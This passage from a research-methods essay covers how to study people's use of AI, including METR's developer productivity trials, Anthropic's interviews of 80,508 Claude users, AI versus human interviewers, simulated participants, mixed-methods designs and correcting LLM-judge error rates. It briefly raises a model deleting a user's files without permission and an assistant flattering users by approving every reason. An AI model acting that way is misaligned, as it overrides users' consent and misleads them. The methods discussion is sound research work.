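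To find out whether people misdescribe their use of AI, researchers would need to interview people whose logs they also have, and ask about particular conversations. Anthropic's later work linking survey answers to usage data is a step towards this. The usage data can't cover what people do with other companies' products or after they close the chat.

All 125 creative professionals interviewed said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that the AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". A questionnaire that asked only whether they wanted to stay in control would have missed this.

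### The developers who felt faster

The best-known example of people misjudging their own use of AI is a trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use it. The researchers calculated the effect of AI as:

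effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI.

The developers had also reported the times themselves, so self-reporting alone doesn't explain the error. They noted the time for each task soon after finishing it, and the coin toss made the two sets of tasks comparable. Their final estimate, however, was an impression of how long everything would have taken in other circumstances. No developer did the same task both ways, so even an honest one couldn't compare the two directly.

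The trial also used qualitative evidence. The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, interviewed the developers and considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown or for the appearance of one. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence on the other ten.

Sixteen developers are a small group, and randomising their tasks doesn't make them a representative sample of all developers. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was no use in other settings, and METR (2025) raised the same concern in a note on how it communicates its research. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, estimated that if the effect of AI varied as much as effects do in medicine and economics, repeat trials might find that tasks took anything from 55 per cent less time with AI to 193 per cent more.

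METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and better tools. The ten who had also been in the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable, and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those it surveyed had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without it.

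Asking people is cheaper, but their own estimates can be wrong. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR looked more closely at seven people who claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two questions. Two of them had public work it could examine, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Their estimates may have been more accurate, or they may have overcorrected.

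Analysing logs didn't settle the question either. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates implied that AI reduced task time by a factor of 1.5 to 13, but the researcher who did the analysis thinks the real gains were substantially lower.

One way to avoid the refusals is to let everyone use AI but vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody had to work without AI or could hold back a task. But the pilot compared only two models on one task, so it can't show how much either model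 helps compared with having none.

The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of today's tools. The finding that people can't easily tell how much time AI saves them will probably hold for longer, because developers still can't do a task for the first time both with and without AI and compare the two.

### Who takes part

Most of the people in studies of chatbot use volunteered, and many came from forums. This can greatly distort estimates of how common an experience is. If 5 per cent of users have been harmed, and they are ten times as likely as other users to answer a call for participants, about a third of the volunteers will have been harmed. Quantitative studies have the same problem. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed answered its survey.

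Researchers can recruit in several ways, report how many people declined, and look for those who gave up on the product or never had any trouble with it. To estimate how common an experience is, they can ask a random sample about it. These methods still miss people who refuse every request to take part, and people deep in a delusion who see nothing to report.

Participants also come mostly from rich countries, and many studies are in English only. The diary-keepers lived mainly in British cities, Milton and colleagues surveyed Americans, and the researchers who studied delusional spirals excluded logs that weren't in English. About half of METR's survey respondents lived in the United States and a quarter in Europe. In Naito's comparison of posts about GPT-4o, Japanese writers expressed attachment twice as often as English ones. Whatever explains the difference, it suggests that participants'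 country and language could matter a great deal.

A study in another country is most informative if the country differs in something the explanation depends on. For example, to test how much it matters that the diary-keepers felt safe from gossip, researchers could interview people who share a phone with their relatives. Countries differ in many ways, though, so a different result would have several possible causes. Researchers also couldn't estimate a worldwide percentage from interviews, even in a dozen countries.

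### Who does the analysis, and when

Analysts tend to notice what they were trained to notice. The psychologists who reviewed the lay counsellors' chatbot, for example, found serious problems that the counsellors had missed. It helps to have people with different training read the same transcripts and look for passages that contradict the main themes. Publishing the transcripts lets outsiders do this too, and Anthropic published those of its 1,250 interviews with the participants' consent. But few people would agree to publish what they tell a chatbot about their marriage. More readers will also produce more interpretations, and there is no formula for choosing between them. Lamont and Swidler point out that fieldworkers have the same difficulty, because they too must interpret what they see.

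Models change faster than researchers can publish. By the time Wu's study of the protests over GPT-4o appeared, OpenAI had retired the model. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording which model people used and when, and by tying their explanations to features instead of product names. If users feel guilty because a chatbot says it is lonely, the explanation applies to any chatbot that says so, and a developer can check whether a new one does. Findings that depend on GPT-4o's particular tone have to be tested again on new models. Users also change, which a record of the model won't capture. In early 2025, developers took part in a METR trial that involved working without AI, but within a year many of their peers were unwilling to do so.

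### Benchmarks have many of the same problems

A benchmark's 5,000 items are also a sample that somebody chose, though they look much more solid than 20 interviews. If five people in one office wrote them all, the large number makes the score precise for those items but doesn't make them resemble what users type. METR notes that benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to score, and that people often worry that the results overstate what models can do in real use. Many benchmarks are in English only. Benchmark designers decide what counts as a good answer, much as an analyst decides what counts as a theme, but their decision is less visible, so a score is usually harder to question than a quotation.

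The attitudinal fallacy can also occur in tests of models. Asking a model whether it would delete a user's files without permission has the same flaw as LaPiere's question to the hotels. The answer shows only what the model says it would do, so the developer still has to give it access to files and observe its behaviour.

Benchmarks have a large advantage when models change, because a developer can run the same items on a new model within hours, while an interviewer has to start again with people who have used it. Benchmarks also have no volunteers who might drop out halfway. But small samples limit them too. If a model handles all 20 of a benchmark's conversations about self-harm well, it could still fail in nearly 14 per cent of such conversations, even if the designers drew those 20 at random from real use.

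## Can AI interviewers remove the limits of small samples?

Most interview studies are small because interviewing takes skilled people's time. A language model can interview thousands of people at once, in their own languages. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic had a version of Claude interview 80,508 people. How much this helps depends on the quality of the interviews and on who agrees to take part.

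### From a plan to a percentage

The company's tool, Anthropic Interviewer, is Claude with instructions for interviewing. As Anthropic describes it, researchers supply a research goal, their hypotheses and advice on good practice. Claude then drafts the questions, and the researchers edit them. During the interview, Claude covers the planned topics but bases its follow-up questions on the answers. If the bookkeeper typed that she used AI "for family stuff", Claude could ask about the last time she did so and what she did afterwards.

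Claude then goes through the transcripts, proposes answers to the research questions and picks out quotations. A separate automated tool groups the answers into themes and estimates how many people raised each one. Human researchers interpret these results.

Anthropic first used the tool to interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. Almost 98 per cent of them rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7. They evidently didn't mind talking to Claude, but they could also have been satisfied with a shallow interview.

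Anthropic conducted the December interviews for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. The company invited people with Claude.ai accounts, and those who accepted came from 159 countries and used 70 languages. Claude asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against their values. Classifiers built on Claude then labelled each person's main hope and all the concerns they had raised.

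The follow-up questions sometimes drew out wishes that people hadn't mentioned at first. Many began by talking about getting more done at work, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, they talked about life outside work. One office worker in Colombia had used the time saved to cook with their mother. A questionnaire would probably have recorded only the wish for productivity.

### Hope and fear in the same people

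When Claude asked what could go wrong, 21.9 per cent of people mentioned the loss of human autonomy, for example through AI making decisions without oversight. People also worried about losing skills or the habit of thinking for themselves (16.3 per cent) and about dependence, isolation or other harm to wellbeing (11.2 per cent). About 11 per cent had no concerns.

Anthropic also compared five benefits with the harms that might accompany them. It counted mentions anywhere in the interview and separated people who had seen the harm themselves from those who only expected it.

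| Benefit | Mentioned by | Related harm | Mentioned by | Had seen the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | Loss of thinking skills | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions | 22% | Unreliable answers | 37% | 29% |
| Emotional support | 16% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
| Saving time | 50% | Time savings that prove illusory | 18% | 17% |
| Economic opportunity | 28% | Losing work to AI | 18% | 4% |

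Interviewees who valued emotional support were about three times as likely as the average interviewee to fear dependence. Of every 1,000 interviewees, about 160 mentioned emotional support, 120 mentioned dependence and 220 mentioned at least one of the two, so about 60 mentioned both (160 + 120 − 220). If the two were unrelated, only about 19 would have mentioned both (0.16 × 0.12 × 1,000). Still, about 100 of the 160 who valued emotional support never mentioned dependence.

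Some individual accounts are more informative than the ratio. A South Korean user talked to Claude more while a friendship was under strain, and believed that this was how they lost the friend. The bookkeeper's story only suggested that this could happen, whereas this user reported that it did, although the friendship might have ended anyway.

### Asking Claude's users about AI, through Claude

Everyone in the study already used Claude, and active users have presumably found it worth using. People who gave up on AI, or never tried it, may see it differently, and a study of users alone would miss that difference. In a survey of Americans, Anthropic found that 54 per cent of those who used AI at work every day worried about losing their job to it, compared with 70 per cent of those who didn't use AI.

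Claude also asked about hopes before fears, and asked for fears that ran against the person's own hopes. Someone who has just praised AI as a confidant may then think of becoming dependent on it. Anthropic acknowledges both problems but argues they can't explain the whole pattern. If the interview's structure were responsible, hope and fear should overlap about equally in all five pairs. Instead, the overlap ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the level expected by chance.

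This argument is weaker than it looks, because some pairs can exceed the chance level of overlap by more than others. Half of all interviewees mentioned saving time, so even if everyone who complained of illusory savings were among them, the overlap would be only twice the chance level. For emotional support, which far fewer people mentioned, it could be more than six times the chance level. The ratios would therefore probably differ even if question order had affected every pair in the same way. Anthropic's correlations, which are less affected by this problem, also differ between pairs, and the weakest is between economic hopes and fears. That is better evidence, but asking a random half of participants about their fears first would be a more direct test.

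Anthropic also argues that we might expect enthusiasts to defend their use of AI, yet those who valued emotional support worried more about the consequences of getting what they wanted than about anyone preventing it. This is a good reason to think their fears were sincere, though it doesn't show how common such fears are among people who declined the interview.

A company that studies its own customers also has an interest in the result. Anthropic chose the questions, the categories and the quotations, though it did publish criticism of its product, including from a user who said Claude had encouraged their narcissism. Outsiders can check its analysis of the earlier interviews against the published transcripts, but for the larger study it offers a searchable selection of quotations. Under its terms for interviews completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic may share study data with outside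 researchers.

Another problem is that Claude is both interviewer and classifier. If it tends to interpret vague answers as hopeful, it may ask a hopeful follow-up question and later label the answer hopeful. More interviews would not cancel out these errors, because the errors are all in the same direction. Anthropic's staff reviewed the published quotations by hand to protect people's privacy, but that review does not test the labels. Human coders and another company's model could label a random sample of the transcripts to measure how often their labels differ from Claude's.

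Not everyone saw Claude as a neutral outsider, either. The South Korean user told the interviewer that they should have talked to the friend, "not you". Some people will be franker with a confidant than with a stranger, but others may soften their criticism to spare Claude's feelings.

### What an interviewer contributes

Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. In May 2026, Cotter, De and Kumar, who teach interview methods, objected in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* that it gathered qualitative data without carrying out qualitative inquiry. They argue that what people tell an interviewer depends partly on the interviewer's own life. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk about debt more easily to an interviewer who did too. Good interviewers also notice tone and demeanour, question their own assumptions and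 tell readers how these may have affected the findings. An AI model has no life history to draw on or account for. Cotter and colleagues add that Anthropic did not disclose the prompts or hypotheses behind Claude's follow-up questions.

Anthropic could fix the last problem by publishing the prompts. The claim about relationships is partly testable, because if a human interviewer gets better material, the difference should be visible in the transcripts.

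*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 41 university students to an AI or a human interviewer, who asked them about seeking help with their studies. All the interviews took place by text chat and used the same guide.

| | AI interviewer (20 students) | Human interviewer (21 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
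| Questions answered, on average | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Specificity of answers (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The AI collected 65 per cent more text than the human interviewers, mainly because it took about 3 seconds to produce a question and they took 39. The differences in specificity and in the length of each answer could be due to chance. But the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points in specificity, which would matter on a five-point scale. Only students talking to the AI skipped questions. They may have felt less rude doing so, or grown tired of its follow-ups.

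The human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and they worked by text chat, without voice or facial expression. The AI was a small model that can run on a researcher's own computer, so a leading model would probably do better. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can match a lightly trained interviewer over text chat, but little evidence of how it compares with an experienced interviewer in person.

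AI and human interviewers can also make similar numbers of mistakes but of different kinds. *AI Conversational Interviewing*, a 2025 experiment by Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, compared five interviews by GPT-4 with six by students who had just had a ten-minute lesson in interviewing. The AI broke the guidelines 72 times per interview and the students 64 times. The students accounted for nearly all the failures to check understanding by restating an answer, while the AI accounted for 88 per cent of the failures to follow up a surprising or unclear answer.

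Praising a remark and moving on is the worst mistake an interviewer can make when the goal is to find new mechanisms. The bookkeeper's most useful remark was that she had "sort of had the conversation already", and nobody learns what she meant if the interviewer doesn't ask.

In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) saw this weakness in a voice interviewer built on a 2025 version of GPT-4o. They labelled all 428 of its turns in interviews with 15 people, mostly undergraduates. Only 4.9 per cent of the turns asked for more detail or an example, while 27.1 per cent merely acknowledged the answer. Of the turns that contained a question, 28.7 per cent contained more than one, although the model's instructions were to ask one at a time. People often answered the first question and forgot the rest. The bot also left long pauses, interrupted people and once ended an interview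 while the participant was still talking.

Newer models may avoid many of these faults, and Zhang and colleagues had deliberately used a simple prompt. But Wuttke and colleagues' interviewer had asked suitable follow-up questions in earlier tests, before its prompt was changed. A successful pilot therefore isn't enough, and researchers who use such a tool need to read some transcripts from the actual study.

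Zhang and colleagues' participants made comments about trust that support part of Cotter and colleagues' objection. Several thought that an organisation that sends a bot to interview people doesn't care enough to send a person. They were mostly thinking of job interviews, which nobody had mentioned to them. But five of the 15 felt more comfortable or more willing to share because no person was watching or judging them. The same lack of pressure made some people less thorough, including one who felt no need to "delve deeper", so people may tell an AI interviewer more secrets but give less detail about each.

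*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them for sensitive topics, but also for studies where emotion isn't central and follow-up questions matter little. This advice is hard to apply to research on emotional dependence on chatbots, because the topic is both sensitive and emotional, and follow-up questions matter a great deal.

Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure how good an interview is. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) examined 343 transcripts from 14 real studies. It found that two common measures for judging AI interviewers, how clear the answers are and how statistically unexpected their wording is, did not significantly predict the quality of the answers. An AI interviewer could score well on both and still collect answers of little use.

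Interviews can also change the opinions they are meant to record. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, randomly assigned 2,243 people to different combinations of fixed questions and AI interviews about immigration and tariffs. The AI interviews produced more reasons, and more specific ones, without making people less satisfied. But people who answered a fixed question and then explained themselves to the AI gave more extreme answers when they were asked the question again. Human interviewers might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't test this. In Anthropic's study, explaining a worry about dependence to Claude may have made some people more worried.

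Small's case-by-case approach depends on an interviewer's judgement over the course of a whole study, which none of these experiments tests. Anthropic's tool adapted within each conversation, but it asked everyone the same core questions. A team could regain some of the flexibility of Small's approach by interviewing a few hundred people at a time and revising the plan between batches, though the judgement would then come from the people who read the transcripts.

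### Interviewing people who don't exist

Some researchers and companies propose replacing the participants as well. They tell a language model to play a participant, such as a 45-year-old student, and then interview it. This is fast and cheap, and it spares real people from reliving painful experiences. In 2023, a startup called Synthetic Users was already advertising user research "without the users".

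In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 qualitative researchers to repeat interviews they had already done with people, this time with GPT-4 simulating the participants. Many were surprised at first by how closely the answers resembled their participants' stories, but they noticed problems after several more questions. The answers were long but mentioned few specific people, places or events. One simulated worker described advantages of management software that managers believe in but workers rarely experience. The model also tended to accept whatever a question assumed, whereas real drivers had told one researcher that an assumption about their apps was wrong.

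The model also produced stereotypes. When a researcher described a student at an elite university without giving any background, the model generated a student with ample resources and a supportive family. When she specified a Latina student from a low-income family, its output focused on what the student's community lacked.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and most of the researchers had been sceptical from the start. Later simulations are more convincing. In *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), experts rated interview excerpts for realism on a four-point scale. Simulated participants averaged 3.51 and real ones 3.34, a difference that could be due to chance.

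Ivey and colleagues built their simulated people to test AI interviewers. They gave each one 200 invented memories, six of which contained findings from a published interview study, and measured how well an interviewer drew out relevant material. To check the method, they ran the same five AI interviewers with 450 real people. Scores from the simulation predicted scores with real people well, with an average correlation of 0.86 across 12 measures. Simulation is a sensible way for developers to find bad interviewers without wasting anyone's time, but the simulated people's memories contained useful findings only because the researchers had put them there.

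More realistic characters wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose that in 2017, before anyone had described guilt towards Replika, a researcher had asked a capable model to play its users. The model might have borrowed from stories about neglected friends and produced a guilty user, but it might just as easily have produced one who felt embarrassed or enjoyed ignoring the app. The transcripts wouldn't have shown which of these feelings real users had. Laestadius and colleagues could tell because they read what users had written. Researchers can use a simulation to come up with mechanisms to look for, but not to establish that a previously undescribed mechanism exists.

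Some of the researchers in Kapania and colleagues' study said they would use simulated participants to try out their questions before meeting real participants. One warned that even then, the model's answers could steer a project towards topics that real people would never have raised.

### What 80,000 interviews can't fix

Interviewing enough real participants does solve the problem of missing rare experiences. Twenty interviews would almost certainly miss something that happens to one user in a thousand, but it would have happened to about 80 of the 80,508 participants. Those cases would be hard to find in the transcripts, because a classifier could easily flag more false cases than real ones, as can happen with chat logs. Somebody would have to read every interview it flagged.

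Large samples also allow comparisons that a small study can't support. Teachers and other educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as average to have seen people lose thinking skills, presumably their students. Only 4 per cent of tradespeople had seen this, although 45 per cent had learned something with AI's help. In a follow-up analysis of the same interviews, Anthropic compared the productivity gains that people in different occupations and pay groups described. Interviews in 70 languages reach people whom English-only studies exclude. East Asian users worried less than average about surveillance and more about losing the ability to think. Coverage was still uneven, with about 23,000 people from North America and about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa.

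Self-selection is as serious a problem with 80,000 volunteers as with 20. If the interviewees were a random sample, the estimate that 11.2 per cent of users worried about dependence and wellbeing would be accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points. But suppose that 20 per cent of all users had this worry, and that they were half as likely as other users to accept the invitation. The study would then have found about 11 per cent, and another 80,000 interviews would have produced the same wrong figure with a smaller margin of error.

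People can also be wrong about themselves, however many are interviewed, as the gap between professionals' accounts of their AI use and Claude's logs suggested. Anthropic now says it may combine interview answers with summaries of Claude usage and compare what the same person says in different studies. This should help track changes over time and identify habits that people misremember. But the usage summaries cover groups, so they can't confirm one person's account.

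Interviewing more people also doesn't give an interviewer more time with each one. A researcher in Kapania and colleagues' study had interviewed occupational therapists who at first said they tried not to separate people with dementia from other residents, but admitted on the fourth day that they often did. A 15-minute interview, whether by a person or an AI, would have recorded only the first answer.

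People may never think to mention some things. In *From Chaos to Innovation* (Johnson, Becker and colleagues, 2026), researchers secretly played an AI assistant in nine families' group chats for four weeks. Parents typed over each other, and one couple moved between house-hunting, a holiday and potty training within 20 minutes. The researchers realised that an assistant for families would need to keep such topics apart. They learned this by watching two people use the assistant together. Anthropic's tool interviews one person at a time, so in the case of the lost friendship, someone would still have to ask the friend.

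## How can alignment researchers combine qualitative work with quantitative evaluation?

Interviews can suggest how an AI system changes people, but testing that idea usually takes a measurement or an experiment. In a mixed-methods study, researchers plan the qualitative and quantitative parts to inform each other. Lorenzini, Osorio-Galeano and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research*, stress that researchers who collect both kinds of data must also decide what each is for and where in the study to combine them.

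### Four designs

Interviews should come first when nobody yet knows what to measure. *How to … do mixed‐methods research* describes a study of prescribing by hospital pharmacists, in which researchers interviewed 27 people, grouped the answers into themes, and turned the themes into questions for a survey of 274. DelusionEval followed a similar order, from reading a few logs to scoring models. In this design, known as exploratory sequential, the measure may leave out whatever the first few people didn't mention.

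An explanatory sequential design starts with quantitative results and then uses interviews to explain them. It suits surprising results, such as METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers down. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the developers' time by 39 per cent, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 per cent. Becker and colleagues could look for reasons because they had asked developers to record their screens during the trial. An explanation found this way still needs a new test, because they considered 21 possible causes and a few may fit by luck.

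Researchers can also use quantitative results to choose whom to interview. *Mixed Methods Research on Family Caregiving for Stroke Survivors* describes a study in which researchers divided caregivers by whether their depression had improved with treatment, then compared what the two groups said.

In a convergent design, researchers collect both kinds of data over the same period and compare them. This works well when each source has a weakness that the other can expose. For example, Anthropic's engineers said they kept design work for themselves, while their logs showed Claude doing more of it. Researchers often present the results in a joint display, a table that puts each number beside the matching interview finding and the conclusion. They should decide beforehand what would count as a disagreement, because disagreements are easy to explain away afterwards.

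Researchers can also add interviews to a randomised trial to learn why an effect occurred. Interviews before the trial help them choose outcomes that matter to people, and interviews during it show whether participants are using the system as intended. Afterwards, researchers can ask participants why the system helped some people and not others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends collecting chat logs, think-aloud sessions and interviews for this purpose.

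Medical researchers have more experience with this design. *The value of qualitative research in randomized controlled trials* (Huang, Gregory and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 207 qualitative studies linked to trials of drugs and devices. One found that glucose monitors had reduced conflict between diabetic children and their parents, which a blood test could not have shown. But only 46 of the studies reported that anyone had acted on the qualitative findings. Some changes may have come after publication, but the figure suggests that researchers often add interviews to a trial without having a use for them.

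### From a broad concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social-science measurement. Developers want to measure things like stereotyping or harm, which they can't observe directly and which people define differently. Social scientists have had the same difficulty with ideology and democracy for over fifty years. Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework from political science with four levels, which they illustrate with text that demeans social groups:

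1. **Broad concept.** This includes everything people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
2. **Defined concept.** The researchers choose particular groups and a definition, and list observable signs, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease.
3. **Instrument.** They decide how to count the signs, for example with trained annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up the counts.
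4. **Score.** They apply the instrument to a sample of the system's outputs.

Researchers then check the result against the earlier levels. A disabled person might point out that the list of signs leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", which would be a fault in the definition that better annotators couldn't fix. A programming error that dropped one sign from the total would be a fault in the instrument. Separating these two kinds of fault also lets people who can't read code join the debate about what to measure.

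According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to an instrument for measuring it. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular tests of stereotyping in language models. Neither defined stereotypes precisely enough, so the crowdworkers who helped make them had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation counts as one. The mismatch between dependence scales and people's own accounts of depending on chatbots may have a similar cause, since the scales' designers had mostly settled on a clinical meaning of dependence.

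Researchers can't use the framework to determine which definition is right, and Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that there is no fixed point at which a measure becomes valid enough. They support their case with arguments and examples but don't test whether evaluations built this way are better. Even so, writing the definition down takes little effort and gives critics something specific to disagree with.

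### An invented study of confidence

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI assistant weakens people's confidence in their own judgement. They study claims handlers at travel insurers, who decide whether to pay for lost suitcases and missed flights. The study and its results are fictional.

Published experiments give researchers reason to expect either answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people more confident and less likely to withhold an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, summarised in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence the AI expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was gone. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested an AI that sometimes declined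 to advise, and found no sign that this changed people's confidence in their own first answers.

The researchers will need a trial to find out whether using AI changes people's confidence, because comparing heavy and light users wouldn't be enough. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that less confident people were more willing to hand decisions to AI, so low confidence could be the cause of heavy use. The trial will also need a measure that can detect a rise in confidence as well as a fall.

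The researchers first define "confidence in one's own judgement" as how sure a handler feels about decisions made without the assistant, on claims the handler has the authority to settle. This is narrower than general self-esteem or a willingness to act without asking anyone. They will also record whether the decisions are correct, because losing some confidence would benefit a handler who had too much.

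### Interviews and a codebook

The researchers interview 24 handlers at an insurer that introduced the assistant a year ago. They choose people who differ in ways that might matter. They interview a new recruit who checks every claim with the assistant, then a new recruit who rarely does, then a veteran who checks every claim. They also look for handlers who think the assistant has made them more confident, and for some who have stopped using it.

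Asking "Has it made you less confident?" would suggest the answer. Each handler instead opens three recent conversations with the assistant and describes what they had thought before they typed anything. The veteran says:

> I'd already decided to pay. She had the receipt, that's all you need. It said pay as well, but it had four reasons, all in order. And I thought, well, I only had the one.

The assistant had agreed with her, and she still came away less sure of herself. Similar stories from other handlers suggest how this happens. A handler reaches a sound decision for a simple reason. The assistant gives a longer argument for the same decision and doesn't mention whether the handler's reason was good enough. The handler concludes that it wasn't, and next time asks before deciding. After some months, the handler has had less practice at settling claims alone and feels less able to do it.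 A survey about how often the assistant overruled people would have missed this.

The researchers turn the central step into a code, *replaces the user's reason*. It applies when a handler has given a decision and a reason, and the assistant argues for a decision without saying whether that reason is sound. If the handler wrote that the receipt was enough, the code applies to a reply that lists four policy clauses, but not to one that begins "Yes, the receipt settles it" and then adds a clause. Two coders label 200 replies separately, measure their agreement with kappa, and rewrite the definition to resolve their disagreements. They then label a new set, because they would agree more about replies they had already discussed.

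### Questions people understand in the same way

The first draft of the questionnaire includes the statement "I trust my own judgement when I decide claims." Before using the questionnaire, the researchers hold cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they arrive at their answers. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* recommends these interviews for finding badly worded items. In one version, called thinking aloud, people report whatever goes through their minds as they read. *Thinking-aloud methodology applied to health questionnaire development and validation* notes that they should not try to analyse these thoughts.

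One handler disagrees with the statement because he isn't allowed to approve claims over £500. Another agrees because she always checks with the assistant and considers that good judgement. If the researchers had kept this wording, she would have scored as confident in the situation they were worried about. They replace the statement with "The assistant is down this morning. How sure would you be of your decisions on claims under £200?" and test the new question on different people.

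*Bridging language barriers in developing valid health policy research tools* reports that critics fault cognitive interviews for their small samples, artificial setting and dependence on the interviewer's judgement. Interviewing people again after the survey, including some with low and middling scores, can partly address these problems. Hossain and Nawmi (2026) did this with a new scale in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, surveying 382 American undergraduates and interviewing 14.

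The scale passed most of its statistical tests, but the interviews revealed problems those tests couldn't detect. Seven students said they used to hand whole assignments to AI, and none of them said they still did. They may have stopped, or they may not have wanted to admit that they hadn't, in which case the scale will underestimate dependence. Another student used AI sparingly out of fear after a disputed accusation of cheating. The scale might give that student the same score as someone who held back in order to learn. Hossain and Nawmi also found that all 14 students mixed several kinds of reliance, which is a good reason not to sort students into types.

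The fictional researchers don't rely on the questionnaire alone, because people may misjudge themselves. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that usage data record tasks and outputs but not whether people could do the work unaided. The main measure is therefore a session in which each handler decides 20 old claims without the assistant and rates their confidence in each decision from 0 to 100. Senior handlers have already agreed on the right answers. The employer never sees individual scores, because handlers who feared for their jobs would exaggerate their confidence.

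### Testing the assistant before testing people

The researchers now prepare two versions of the assistant that differ in one instruction. The revised version must first say whether the handler's own reason is sound.

A five-turn test shows whether the instruction works. A language model plays a handler, who gives a decision and a reason and then reacts to the replies. In a third of the scripts, the handler's reason is wrong. Without those scripts, a version that approved of every reason would score well, though it might keep people confident simply by flattering them.

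Simulated handlers may not behave like real ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) was built because no benchmark tested how well simulated users stand in for people. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) used simulated users to explore how human-like models seemed, then checked the results against real people's perceptions. The researchers make a similar check by having 50 real handlers talk to both versions.

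An LLM judge then applies the code to 1,000 replies from each version. It flags 46 per cent of the ordinary version's replies and 10 per cent of the revised version's.

### Correcting the judge's count

The judge makes mistakes, so these are not the true rates. To correct them, the researchers need two figures from replies that people have labelled by hand. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of all other replies that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged replies are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

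observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for LLM judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed rate of 10 per cent corrects to (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7 per cent. Of 1,000 replies, about 67 are real cases. The judge correctly flags 53 of them and wrongly flags 47 of the other 933, for a total of 100.

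If specificity is 0.90 instead, the judge would flag 10 per cent of replies even if none were real cases, and the corrected rate is zero.

| Version | Flagged by the judge | Corrected, specificity 0.95 | Corrected, specificity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46% | 54.7% | 51.4% |
| Revised | 10% | 6.7% | 0% |

A small error in the estimated specificity therefore matters a great deal when the behaviour is rare. If the judge was right about 95 of 100 harmless replies, its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98, so the revised version's true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10 per cent. Labelling several hundred more harmless replies would narrow this range, but the researchers can already be confident that the two versions differ.

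*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on a classifier that compared points made in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier found 61 of 70 real matches and correctly rejected 91 of 94 other pairs. To show how uncertain the corrected rates were, the researchers recalculated them 10,000 times with resampled data.

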